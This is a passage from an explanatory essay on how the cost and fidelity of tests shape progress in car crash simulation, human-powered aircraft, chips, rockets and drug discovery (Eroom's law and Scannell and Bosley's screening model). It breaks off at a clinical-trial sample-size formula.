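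Suppose a new car has 40 faults. Simulation can reveal 32 of them but misses the other 8, which come from details the digital model leaves out. Each round of simulation costs €25,000 and reveals half of the remaining faults it can detect. A prototype costs €100,000 and reveals half of all remaining faults. The designer repairs the faults found in each round before starting the next.

| Round | Faults left | Found by simulation | Cost per fault | Found by a prototype instead | Cost per fault |
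|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 16 | €1,563 | 20 | €5,000 |
| 2 | 24 | 8 | €3,125 | 12 | €8,333 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | €6,250 | 8 | €12,500 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | €12,500 | 6 | €16,667 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | €25,000 | 5 | €20,000 |

The designer should simulate four times and then build a prototype. Halving the price of simulation would make only one more round worthwhile, which would find one more fault. A more accurate digital model that could reveal 36 of the faults instead of 32 would help more, leaving about 6 after four rounds instead of 10.

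The table leaves out the cost of fixing problems, which rises as a design matures. Alexander cites studies of car development in which the cost of fixing a problem grew up to tenfold with each phase it went unnoticed. If a fix in the example costs €5,000 during simulation and €50,000 once there are prototypes, the designer should run six rounds of simulation instead of four. Carmakers call this early search for problems front-loading.

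Some of the circuit designers in Thomke's study switched from simulation to prototypes too early, because they had used up the time scheduled for simulation or because of rivalry between the simulation and prototype teams.

Prototypes are imperfect tests too. Workers build them by hand, sometimes with parts from an older model, and the design keeps changing in the meantime. Two of Alexander's interviewees recalled cases in which someone dismissed wind noise in a prototype as a quirk of that car. In both cases, the production cars had the same problem.

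### Why development can take as long as before

Thomke and Takahiro Fujimoto of the University of Tokyo extended an earlier survey of carmakers to cover 72 projects between 1980 and 1999. *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the results. By the late 1990s, American and European companies had more detailed crash simulations than Japanese companies did, but Japan's lead in development speed and efficiency had widened again. The number of physical prototypes per project had not fallen significantly.

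One reason was that engineers who had learned from physical cars for decades did not trust the simulations. Some built extra prototypes to check them, so their companies paid for both simulations and prototypes. Thomke thought this distrust was justified for some kinds of test but wasteful for crash tests. The savings may also have come too late to appear in the survey, which would fit Alexander's account from 2009. Stricter safety rules may have required more tests.

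Running simulations early may have mattered more than making them detailed. Some Japanese companies ran their first crash simulations within months of starting to lay out the car, months earlier than their Western rivals. The early models were probably crude, but they led engineers from different departments to solve problems together while the design was still easy to change. The survey can't show that early simulation caused the Japanese lead, because the companies differed in other ways. For example, Japanese engineers more often ran the software themselves instead of handing the work to specialists. BMW had to reorganise how its departments worked together before it could benefit from testing virtual cars during design.

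Even a fast test is of little use if its results arrive too late to change the design. The presses that stamp a car's outer panels cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars and take two or three years to build, so companies fix the car's outer shape early. One of Alexander's interviewees had asked for a two-millimetre change to the pillar beside the windscreen, which would have made the cabin two decibels quieter. The company refused because it had already committed to the tooling. Faster simulation would not have made the presses quicker to build, but an earlier simulation might have revealed the noise while the pillar could still be changed.

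Better simulation did not always speed up the design work itself either. In *Evolution of ACA*, a lecture on the history of computational aerodynamics, Raj (2020) recalls a conversation at an engineers' party in 1991 about the YF-22, a prototype American fighter. Someone asked how many more design cycles the more advanced CFD programs had made possible, and the answer was zero.

Aircraft makers also have to satisfy regulators. In 2008, Ball described certification as "by demonstration", with certification by simulation still in the future. Calculations already counted for some purposes. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Then & Now Under Stress*, a manager on the 787 programme said certification was based on "analysis supported by test", but Boeing still loaded a full-scale section of the wing's main structure until it broke.

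### Official approval and learned simulators

German regulators now accept some simulated crashes in place of physical ones. In February 2026, BMW announced that the Federal Motor Transport Authority had recognised its simulations as equivalent to certain crash tests that a new model must pass before sale. Inspectors from TÜV SÜD, a testing company, first audited the method. BMW had been checking its simulations against physical crashes for around twenty years, so it had already paid for many of the physical tests needed to make the simulations credible.

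Later that year, BMW Group (2026) announced a project with the French company Mistral AI to analyse its simulated crashes using artificial intelligence. BMW runs thousands of these simulations every week. Engineers can also use machine learning to replace part of the simulation. They train a neural network on finished simulations until it can predict the result for a new shape without working through every step.

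Such a network approximates the full simulation, which itself only approximates real performance. Suppose the network's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the simulation's, and the simulation's have a correlation of 0.8 with real performance. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the network's fidelity is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The formula for a single round gives a gain of 2.01σ from 100 full simulations, where σ is the spread of the candidates' true values, and 2.77σ from the network if it could test 10,000 candidates for the same money.

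This calculation leaves out the simulations needed to train the network. It also assumes that the network is equally accurate on every candidate, but its errors are likely to grow for shapes unlike those in its training data. Engineers can catch some of these errors by running the full simulation on the candidates with the best predicted performance, though they will still miss any good design whose predicted performance was wrongly poor.

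## Quick prototypes: human-powered aircraft, programmable chips and rockets

Designers can test the real thing if it is cheap enough to build and break. Such a test has a fidelity close to 1, so progress depends mainly on how much each trial costs and how soon the next one can follow. Builders of a pedal-powered aircraft, electronic circuits and rockets have all worked this way, though they still used some calculation or simulation.

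### The Gossamer Condor

In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered a prize for human-powered flight. To win, a pilot had to fly a figure of eight around two pylons half a mile apart, at least ten feet up at the start and finish. The prize began at about £5,000 and had risen to £50,000 by the time Paul MacCready, an American engineer, won it in 1977. In the *Paul B. MacCready Oral History Interview* (Lippincott, 2003), he recalled that earlier teams had built about a dozen aircraft. The British aircraft flew about 500 feet and a Japanese group's flew about 1,000, but they crashed when their pilots tried to turn, and repairs took six months.

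MacCready owed about $100,000, roughly the value of the prize. His first sketches resembled the British designs, so he gave up. Then, on a family holiday in the summer of 1976, he worked out the effect of making a hang glider three times as long and wide but no heavier. The wing would have nine times the area. Lift is proportional to area times the square of the speed, so the larger glider could carry the same weight at a third of the speed. Its drag would not change, because the ratio of drag to lift depends mostly on shape. Power is drag times speed, so it would also fall to a third. A good hang glider with a 30-foot span needs about 1.25 horsepower, and the enlarged one would need about 0.4, which a very good cyclist can produce.

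MacCready's team built the aircraft, the Gossamer Condor, from aluminium tubes, wire and plastic film. In its final form it had a 96-foot wingspan and weighed only 70 pounds without its pilot. In *Gossamer Condor*, Lambie (1978), one of the builders, recalls MacCready explaining that it could be so light because the rules required a height of only ten feet, so it would not have far to fall if anything broke.

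The Condor made its first pedal-powered flight on 26 December 1976 at Mojave, California, and stayed up for 40 seconds. MacCready estimated that it made about 150 flights there that winter. If each flight had been followed by a six-month repair, that many flights would have taken 75 years.

But the Condor would not turn. The team tried ailerons, rudders, and flaps that raised the drag on one wing, but nothing worked well enough. Lissaman, Jex and MacCready (1979), in *Aerodynamics of Flight at Speeds Under 5m/s*, trace the problem to the air that a wing must push aside as it tilts. This air hardly matters in an ordinary aircraft, but MacCready estimated that the air moving with the Condor had about four times the aircraft's mass.

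A small model flown in air would have been too heavy relative to the surrounding air to show this effect. MacCready therefore pushed a balsa model with a three-foot span through his swimming pool, where the denser water made the ratio about right. Within five minutes he had confirmed the effect and had a good idea of the remedy, narrower wingtips. His colleagues also used a computer program that let them design half a dozen wing cross-sections in an hour.

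The team moved to Shafter, another Californian airfield, and flew a new version with narrower wingtips in March 1977. It flew for longer but still slid to the ground in turns. After a crash, the team rebuilt it with a lever that twisted the wings, as the Wright brothers had done, but in the opposite direction from usual. In a turn, the inner wingtip moves more slowly than the outer one and loses lift, so it has to meet the air at a steeper angle. According to a team member's account in *SoarTech 7*, several people had suggested this earlier, but MacCready had assumed, without calculating, that such gentle turns would not need it. When he did the calculation, he found that the twist was essential. Doing it sooner could have saved the team some test flights.

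On 23 August 1977 the racing cyclist Bryan Allen flew the course in about seven and a half minutes.

The Health Care Blog's *You are Solving the Wrong Problem* gives a popular version of this story, in which MacCready decided that the real problem was to build a plane he could rebuild in hours instead of months. In that version, he sometimes flew three or four different planes in a day and won half a year later. MacCready's own account begins with the calculation about power. According to *Pedaling Through The Sky* by Monroe, who watched the tests and interviewed MacCready, quick repairs were part of the plan, but the project took a full year. The team could mend a snapped spar in hours or days, but rebuilding and re-covering a wing took two weeks. The air at Mojave was usually calm enough for only about half an hour each morning, which left little time to fly several different planes. Lissaman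 and colleagues also reject the idea that they designed the Condor by "random cut and try".

The popular version is still right that the Condor's builders learned much faster than their rivals. *The Gossamers*, a history of the aircraft, says the Condor soon spent more time in the air than all other human-powered aircraft combined. But its low power needs were just as important as quick repairs, since a heavier aircraft could not have stayed up long enough to test a turn.

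### Programmable and custom chips

Electronic engineers can put a circuit on a custom chip, which a factory makes to order, or on a programmable chip, which they can reprogram themselves. An engineer who finds a mistake in a custom chip has to pay for another production run and wait for it. With a programmable chip, the engineer can load a corrected design and test it within minutes.

Thomke's study of circuit designers examined when they switched from simulation to prototypes and also compared similar projects that used programmable and custom chips. The projects with custom chips took 2.2 times as many person-months, and Thomke attributed just over 43% of the difference to how the engineers experimented. If a project takes 10 person-months with a programmable chip, the custom version takes 22. A little over 5 of the 12 extra person-months come from the different approach to testing, which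 alone would make the custom project take about one and a half times as much work.

Engineers with programmable chips built many prototypes, as one would expect when each costs almost nothing. In the earlier example of a car with 40 faults, the designer's best plan was to simulate four times before building a €100,000 prototype. If a prototype cost €30,000, finding faults with the first one would cost €1,500 each, compared with €1,563 for simulation, so the designer should build it before running any simulations.

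This is much closer to a controlled comparison than the story of a single aircraft, because the projects were similar but differed in the cost of changing the design. However, programmable chips usually cost more per unit and run more slowly, so a company making a fast product in large numbers has good reason to choose a custom chip. Such a product may also take more work to design, whichever chip it uses. Comparing similar projects reduces this problem but may not remove it.

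### Falcon 9 and NASA's cost estimates

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is well known for building rockets quickly and learning from their failures. Its supporters often point to the low cost of its Falcon 9 rocket, first launched in 2010. In *Statement on Launch Costs from SpaceX CEO Elon Musk*, Musk put the cost of developing it, from the start of design to first launch, at just over $300 million. NASA used a standard cost model to estimate what such a rocket should cost and reported the results in *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011). Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays a company's costs and adds a fee, whereas under a fixed-price contract the company bears any overrun.

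| NASA's estimate | Contract | Test rockets included | Cost (millions of 2010 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with NASA's usual methods | Cost-plus | 1 | 3,977 |
| First, with a more commercial approach | Cost-plus | 1 | about 1,700 |
| Revised after a visit to SpaceX | Cost-plus | 2 | 1,383 |
| Revised after a visit to SpaceX | Fixed price | 2 | 443 |

People who conclude from the top row alone that SpaceX built the rocket for less than a tenth of what NASA would have spent are relying on first estimates that were based partly on wrong information. For example, NASA's staff had counted some of the rocket's structure as electronics and had not known how much SpaceX was reusing from its smaller Falcon 1. The last estimate is fairly close to SpaceX's figure, but NASA produced it after seeing how SpaceX worked, so it is not an independent check.

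About half of the gap between the last two rows arises because the fixed-price estimate leaves out the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for unexpected costs. Most of the rest comes from assuming no government oversight, stable requirements, an efficient team and a small management structure. None of these assumptions concerns how engineers test. SpaceX attributed its savings mainly to a small workforce, efficient use of its buildings and equipment, and doing work in-house. It estimated that every dollar of work it sent to a subcontractor would really cost $3 to $5.

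The estimates are therefore weak evidence that quick prototypes made Falcon 9 cheap. Low costs may partly explain the quick prototypes, since a company that builds rockets cheaply can afford to lose some. SpaceX had also made some of its mistakes on Falcon 1, whose first three launches failed. According to a company statement in SpaceNews, SpaceX's total spending of $800 million included five Falcon 1 flights, Falcon 9 and the Dragon spacecraft.

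### Starship and the Space Launch System

SpaceX has been more open about testing Starship, a much larger rocket, until it fails. Starship consists of a booster and a spacecraft, and SpaceX wants to catch both with mechanical arms on the launch tower and reuse them. On the first full test flight, in April 2023, the rocket lost control and broke up about four minutes after launch. It first reached orbit on its 14th flight, on 28 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026). SpaceX had aimed many of the earlier flights just short of orbit so that a failed spacecraft would fall back to Earth instead of staying in space. The 14th flight released 26 satellites, but SpaceX cut it short because an engine had shut down early.

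On the 15th flight, on 13 November, SpaceX planned to catch both the booster and the spacecraft for the first time. It called off the booster's catch over safety concerns, Cosmic Log's *Starship soars, but SpaceX misses out on booster catch* (2026) reported, and lost the booster in the Gulf of Mexico. The spacecraft released another 26 satellites, and the tower's arms caught it when it returned. This was the first time SpaceX had caught a Starship returning from space, according to PBS News' *SpaceX's Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms* (2026).

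Starship's 15 flights were about three months apart on average. That is fast for a giant rocket, but the Condor made more flights in one winter than Starship would make in 35 years at that rate.

NASA took the opposite approach with the Space Launch System, its own giant rocket. Engineers spent more than a decade on design and ground tests, and the rocket reached orbit on its first flight, in November 2022, about six years behind the original schedule. Starship took 14 flights to reach orbit, but it can carry more. SpaceX also designed it for reuse, whereas each Space Launch System rocket flies once and costs around $2 billion.

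The two programmes differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which method of testing is better. NASA used cost-plus contracts for much of its rocket, and Congress pressed the agency to reuse parts and contractors from the space shuttle. SpaceX could change Starship's design without asking Congress. NASA planned to put astronauts on its rocket's second flight, so it needed a high chance of success almost immediately, while SpaceX could fly Starship many times with nobody on board. SpaceX also plans to build Starships in large numbers, which spreads the cost of a factory over many rockets and makes each one easier to replace. NASA expected to fly its rocket about once a year at most, and losing one could have stopped the programme for years.

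### When testing to failure works

A team can learn by breaking things only if it can replace them quickly and cheaply. The Condor's builders had a hangar full of tubing for repairs, and a circuit designer who loads a bad design onto a programmable chip loses a few minutes. Whether a team can work this way depends on the money and time it loses when a test fails, not on the price of a successful test. The British human-powered aircraft were not especially expensive to fly, but their builders lost half a year to each crash.

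A team must also be able to find out why a test failed. Flights at Mojave repeatedly showed that the Condor would not turn, but the team started to understand why only when they towed it behind a car and measured the drag with a spring scale. An early failure can also prevent a team from discovering later ones. Starship broke up after four minutes in 2023, so SpaceX could not find out whether its heat shield would survive the return from space until a later flight got that far.

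Failures must not hurt anyone, either. The Condor flew at about 10 miles an hour, a few feet above the runway, and its pilot could jump out if the spar broke. The Condor's successor, the Gossamer Albatross, had a worse crash in 1978 that destroyed the fuselage, but Allen escaped with minor cuts and scrapes. Large rockets are harder to test safely. When a Starship broke up in January 2025, debris fell over the Turks and Caicos Islands in the Caribbean, and airliners had to change course.

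Even when all of this holds, test flights are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. A fault that destroys half of all flights will probably show up within two or three. A rocket with a 1% chance of failing on each flight has about a 90% chance of completing ten in a row, so its builders may think it safe. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, they would need 299 consecutive successes, which would take about 76 years at Starship's average pace so far. Before putting people on board, engineers also rely on calculations and on ground tests of individual parts, which they can repeat far more often than a launch.

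## Drug discovery: cheaper screening and costlier drugs

The real test of a medicine is a trial in people, which takes years and can injure someone if the candidate is bad. Drug companies therefore cannot test medicines to failure as rocket makers test rockets, and they rely on surrogate tests to decide which candidates to try in people. A typical modern project starts with a target, usually a protein that seems to play a part in a disease. Chemists screen a collection of compounds for any that act on the target, modify the best ones, and test the modified compounds in cells and animals. The few that pass enter human trials. Phase I mainly checks safety, Phase II looks for signs of benefit, and Phase III measures the benefit in larger groups.

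Between 1950 and 2010, many of the early tests became hundreds or thousands of times cheaper or faster, while the research cost of each new drug rose about a hundredfold.

### Eroom's law

From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research and development (R&D) halved about every nine years. At that rate, it fell about a hundredfold over the sixty years. Jack Scannell and three co-authors named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips.

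Scannell explains in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the figure is the number of new chemical and biological drugs approved each year by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, divided by the drug and biotechnology industry's R&D spending in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars. Almost all of the fall comes from rising spending. Approvals varied between about 20 and 30 a year until around 2010, and Munos (2009), who analysed the roughly 1,200 new drugs approved since 1950, also found that companies' output had been essentially constant. The Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* puts R&D spending at $83 billion in 2019, about ten times the yearly amount in the 1980s after adjusting for inflation.

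The figure is crude. It counts a drug that saves millions of lives the same as one that barely improves on its predecessor, and approval requires much more evidence today than in the 1960s. Most of the spending in any year also goes to drugs that will reach the market much later, if ever. But these faults are unlikely to explain a hundredfold fall.

The 2012 paper proposed four causes, which Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarises. The "better than the Beatles" problem is that a new drug must improve on older ones that still work and have become cheap, as if every new song had to beat a free Beatles catalogue that nobody tired of. The "cautious regulator" problem is that each drug scandal leads to stricter rules, which regulators rarely relax. The "throw money at it" tendency is to answer competition with more staff and bigger budgets. The "basic research–brute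 force" bias is to overestimate how much molecular biology and mass screening improve a drug's chances in human trials.

Scannell said in a recent interview with Lubroth, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that all four still broadly explain the years up to 2010. He would rename the cautious regulator problem, because regulators reflect what society expects. Few people would want to return to the 1950s, when doctors treated many patients as experimental material.

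### Why cheaper screening should have helped

The brute-force bias concerns the early tests, which became much cheaper. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) gives several examples. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods of making many related compounds at once let a chemist produce perhaps 800 times as many in a year. Testing a collection of compounds against a protein became ten times cheaper after the mid-1990s. Working out a protein's three-dimensional structure came to need less than a thousandth of the labour it had taken 50 years earlier. The first human genome sequence cost $3 billion and took more than ten years, according to *Managing risks in drug discovery*, but sequencing a genome later cost about $1,000 and took a few days.

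Savings on early tests have a limited direct effect. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* reports that the development stage, which follows discovery and preclinical work, takes 50% to 58% of R&D costs. Even if all the earlier work were free, the same budget would pay for at most twice as many drugs.

Companies hoped to gain more indirectly, by searching more compounds and finding better ones that would fail less often in expensive trials. But *Innovation crisis in the pharmaceutical industry* (Laermann-Nguyen and Backfisch, 2021), a survey of the evidence, found that success rates had fallen, while development times and the cost per drug had risen.

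### Scannell and Bosley's model

Scannell and Bosley treat drug development as a search for rare good candidates through a series of imperfect filters. A candidate's true value, R, is its usefulness in patients, and Y is its test score. As in the earlier formula for the gain from a round of testing, both are normally distributed, and their correlation, ρ, is the test's fidelity, which drug researchers call predictive validity.

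The earlier formula gave credit for any improvement over a typical candidate, whereas a drug that narrowly fails its trials is worth almost nothing. Scannell and Bosley therefore add two thresholds:

1. A candidate is good if R is at least r. If only one candidate in 1,000 would succeed in patients, r is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean.
2. A candidate passes the test if Y is at least y. A company that can screen 10,000 candidates for each one it takes forward can set y so high that only the top 1 in 10,000 pass.

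The chance that a candidate is good, given that it passed, is then

P(R ≥ r and Y ≥ y) / P(Y ≥ y)

The table gives this chance when one candidate in 1,000 is good.

| Candidates screened for each that passes | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.6% | 11% | 24% | 44% |

A later paper by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022), gives one such comparison. For a company that screens 10,000 candidates, raising the fidelity from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the chance of success from 5% to 10%. At a fidelity of 0.4, the company would need to screen about 40 times as many candidates to get the same benefit. In the earlier formula, this rise in fidelity increases the gain by only a quarter. It matters more here because good candidates are so far from average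 that a poor test hardly ever distinguishes them from bad ones that score well by luck.

Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, a change of 0.1 in a test's fidelity had a larger effect than a tenfold change in the number of candidates, and in some cases it could offset a hundredfold change. More screening helps most when the test is already good. At a fidelity of 0.2, screening 10,000 times as many candidates raises the chance of success only from 0.5% to 1.6%. Switching to a cheaper test can even reduce a company's chance of success. Going from 10,000 candidates at a fidelity of 0.6 to a million at 0.4 lowers it from 19% to 11%.

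A real pipeline has several filters in a row. If the search starts with A good candidates and U bad ones, the odds that a survivor is good are

(A/U) × (T₁/F₁) × (T₂/F₂) × …

where T is the share of good candidates that pass each filter and F the share of bad ones. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and each filter passes half of the good candidates and 5% of the bad. Each filter then improves the odds tenfold, so two of them bring the odds to 1 in 10, but they also throw away three quarters of the good candidates.

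Adding filters is therefore a poor substitute for one accurate test. Scannell and Bosley compared pipelines in which a tenth of candidates were good and each threshold was set at the top tenth of scores. To find a good candidate, a company had to screen 14 with one test at a fidelity of 0.9, 33 with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three tests at 0.6. The tests were also correlated with each other, so a later test often repeated the mistakes of an earlier one. A second test can even make selection worse if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with results in patients. Agreement between two laboratory tests is weak evidence that either predicts what a drug will do in people.

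Scannell and Bosley got broadly similar results with distributions other than the normal. Their conclusions depend on good candidates being rare, so the conclusions apply more to the early stages of research than to late trials.

A harder problem is that researchers can seldom measure ρ. Companies test only a tiny fraction of candidates in people, and they choose those for their high scores, so nobody learns which of the rejected ones would have worked. Even with a fair sample, researchers would need results for hundreds of candidates to distinguish a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence. The model shows that small, unnoticed losses of fidelity could have cancelled the benefit of cheap screening, but evidence that they did has to come from particular diseases.

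### Good and poor disease models

In drug research, a disease model is an animal, a cell culture or any other stand-in for a patient. Scannell and colleagues contrast two searches for antibacterial drugs. In the early 1930s the German scientist Gerhard Domagk tested at most several hundred dyes, using infected mice as well as bacteria in dishes, and found Prontosil, the first useful antibacterial drug of its kind. One forerunner of Prontosil protected the mice but had no effect in a dish, because the body first had to convert it into its active form. Domagk would have rejected that dye if he had used only dishes.

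By 1995 companies were instead screening huge collections of compounds against single bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline, a British drug company, ran 67 of these screens with up to 500,000 compounds each and found no broad-spectrum candidate worth testing in people. In total, 34 companies ran more than 125 screens without finding a credible candidate. A test on an isolated protein cannot show whether a compound will get into a living bacterium or whether the bacterium will pump it out.

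If Domagk's tests had a fidelity of 0.8 and the later companies' protein screens had one of 0.2, the best of 200 compounds in his search would be roughly five times as likely to work as the best of ten million in theirs. Those fidelities are assumptions, and the comparison is not entirely fair, because the companies wanted drugs that would kill many kinds of bacteria, which is harder, and their collections contained few suitable compounds. But from the 1940s to the 1960s, the industry found many broad-spectrum antibiotics with tests much like Domagk's.

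The search for hepatitis C drugs gives better evidence, because researchers can compare the same disease before and after a new test. Scientists isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, so they had no reliable way to see whether a drug stopped it. A decade later, Volker Lohmann and colleagues created replicons, shortened versions of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves inside cultured cells. Some carry a firefly gene that makes the cells glow, so a machine can measure the amount of copying from the light. Companies used replicons to develop the first drugs that act directly on the virus, including sofosbuvir, and these now cure most patients. Replicons leave out much of the virus but keep the copying machinery that the drugs attack, so they were accurate enough for this purpose, and they were cheap enough for mass screening.

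Animal tests can be misleading too. By 2007, researchers had reported some benefit in animals for at least 883 candidate stroke drugs and had tried 97 in people, but only aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug alteplase clearly worked. One reason was that animals were treated sooner. Across 19 animal studies of the drug tirilazad, the median delay between stroke and treatment was 10 minutes, compared with five hours in the failed human trials. Animal researchers also usually measured the size of the damaged area, while doctors wanted to know whether patients recovered their abilities. Rat brains also differ from human brains in their share of white matter, the brain's wiring, which is less than 10% in rats but about half in humans. Testing more rats would have reduced the random error in these studies but not the mismatch with patients.

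For decades, researchers tested drugs on cancer cells that grow quickly in dishes or in mice. The drugs they found worked well against fast-growing cancers such as childhood leukaemias, but much less well against most others. Some colon cancers take ten weeks or more to double in size, whereas some blood cancers take as little as a day. Later drugs targeted specific mutations that drive a cancer's growth, but researchers still relied on samples that were genetically much more uniform than an advanced tumour. The tissue grafted into a mouse is typically about a thousandth the size of even a small human tumour, so it often lacks the resistant cells that let the cancer return. As of 2018, only about 5% of Americans with advanced cancer could expect to benefit from these targeted drugs.

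### Why good models go out of use

Scannell and Bosley propose that the best disease models fall out of use because they lead to good drugs. Stomach ulcers are an example. In the early 1970s the British pharmacologist James Black and his colleagues tested drugs that reduce stomach acid, sometimes measuring acid, the drug's level in the body and its side effects in the same animals. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds, but Scannell told Lubroth that it was remarkably informative. The research produced safe and effective drugs. Once their patents expired they became cheap, and companies had little reason to use the model again.

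Poor models don't lead to such drugs, so the disease remains profitable to work on and researchers keep using the poor model because they have no better one. The average fidelity of the models in use can therefore fall even if no model gets worse. Suppose five diseases have models with fidelities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, an average of 0.56. If companies develop such drugs for the first two and move on, the average for the remaining three is 0.43.

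Companies could build better models, but they find it hard to profit from them. They can patent a new molecule, but if a better model leads them to a new target, rivals can learn from the first human results that the target works and make their own drugs against it. Academics gain little from spending years checking whether one kind of mouse predicts results in people. Managers can easily count the compounds their laboratories screen, but can only guess how well a test predicts a drug's effects in people. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of 28 dossiers for drugs entering Phase I. Fewer than a third gave any reason for the choice of animal model, and none compared it with the alternatives.

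### Weighing the explanations

A common rival explanation is that researchers have already found the easy drugs. Scannell and Bosley object that this is circular if the only evidence that the remaining drugs are hard to find is that companies are finding fewer per dollar. Chemists could still make a practically unlimited number of compounds, and many biological targets remain unexploited. But Scannell and Bosley's own account is partly a version of this explanation, in which diseases with accurate models are scarce.

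Competition from older drugs is also hard to separate from declining fidelity. The share of American prescriptions filled with cheap generic drugs rose from about a third in 1994 to over 90% today. Companies left areas with good generics, such as antibiotics and antidepressants, for diseases where earlier research had failed. These diseases tend to have poor models, so both explanations predict the same overall trend.

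Unlike poor models, regulation and rising trial costs make development more expensive even for a drug that works. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the candidates that enter Phase I win approval, and that failures account for about 75% of the cost of developing a drug. If companies could avoid every failure, a new drug would therefore cost a quarter as much. But the cost per drug has risen a hundredfold since 1950, so a quarter of today's cost is still 25 times the 1950 cost, including failures. Spending on failures therefore cannot explain the whole rise, and taking a successful drug through development must also have become far more expensive.

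Stricter rules probably account for some of that increase. Better existing drugs may account for more, because they leave less room for improvement, and a trial has to be larger to detect a smaller improvement. Halving the difference between two treatments roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. Companies also had more money to spend. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its R&D spending, and for decades afterward they grew quickly enough to cover rising research costs. National totals are not enough to determine how much each factor contributed.

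The histories of individual diseases better show why cheap screening did not help. Stricter regulation cannot explain why hepatitis C research suddenly became productive after replicons appeared, since the drugs still had to satisfy the same regulators. It also cannot explain why screening hundreds of thousands of compounds yielded no antibacterial candidate fit for a trial. The low fidelity of the tests explains both. It therefore explains well why cheap tests did not help, but only partly explains the hundredfold rise in cost.

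### The trend since 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. The FDA approved 60% more new drugs between 2010 and 2019 than in the previous decade, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Spending also grew, so the number of drugs per billion dollars has stayed roughly flat, as Scannell told Lubroth.

Other measures kept getting worse for some time. The average cost of developing a drug at the world's largest companies rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to nearly $2 billion in 2019, and their expected return on R&D fell from 10.1% to 1.5%, according to Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*. Scannell thinks returns may have improved slightly in the last year or two, mainly because new weight-loss drugs have succeeded.

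Part of the rise in approvals comes from drugs for rare diseases, so the average new drug can now treat fewer patients. Many rare diseases result from a fault in a single gene. Researchers can model these diseases fairly accurately by putting the same fault into a cell or an animal, which is much harder to do for common diseases with many causes. Constantin notes in *Rough Diamonds* that drugs aimed at targets with genetic support are more than twice as likely to succeed in trials. This fits the idea that fidelity limits progress. However, many rare diseases had no good older drug to beat, so the recovery is also consistent with the Beatles problem.

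### AI-designed drugs and alternatives to animal tests

AI can now propose molecules and predict their properties far faster than chemists can make and test them. Whether this produces more good drugs depends on the data used to train the AI. Scannell told Lubroth that an AI trained on data from poor disease models will only give wrong answers faster. He thinks some early AI companies chose biological tests because they were easy to automate, much as drug companies had done with protein screens. He is more hopeful about companies that start from human data or realistic tests and then use AI to run them on a larger scale, because he thinks high fidelity and high volume are very powerful together. Scannell has an interest in this argument because he has sold advice to companies that develop disease models.

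So far, AI has not reduced the industry's costs or sped up development overall, according to Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R and D returns*, and is probably adding to the cost of each drug. Results for individual drugs are mixed. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. AI had helped choose the drug's target and design the molecule. The trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and lung capacity is only a marker for how long and how well patients will live. In the same year Recursion, another AI drug company, dropped a treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of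 benefit.

Late in 2025 the Japanese company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug designed with physics simulation and machine learning, had succeeded in two Phase III trials. Doctors were already using another drug that acts on the same protein. Computation therefore helped with the chemistry, after earlier human trials had shown that the protein was a good target. Rentosertib is a harder test of AI, because no approved drug had shown that its target mattered in the disease it is meant to treat.

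In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibody drugs and some other drugs, in favour of computer models and tests on human cells. One such test uses an organ-on-a-chip, a small device in which living human cells reproduce some functions of an organ. Using human cells avoids the differences between species, but the test can still miss harm that depends on something the chip leaves out, such as another organ or months of exposure.

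Researchers can check a test's predictions more easily for side effects than for cures, because many drugs with known side effects have already reached patients. Scannell and colleagues describe an industry group's proposed standard for tests of liver damage. Developers would run their test on drugs known to injure human livers and on safer drugs from the same chemical classes, to see whether it can tell them apart. This kind of check is harder for a disease such as Alzheimer's, because few drugs have worked against it.

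## Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

Trials in people often rely on surrogate tests too. Patients want to live longer or feel better, but a trial may instead measure a marker that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, the size of a tumour or the amount of virus in the blood. The outcome a trial measures is its endpoint, and a marker measured in place of survival or health is a *surrogate endpoint*. The 12-week trial of rentosertib used lung capacity as a surrogate endpoint.

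### Why markers make trials smaller

A trial that counts deaths has to be large, because most patients in either group will survive and chance alone can produce a small difference between the groups. A standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

n = 8.56 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

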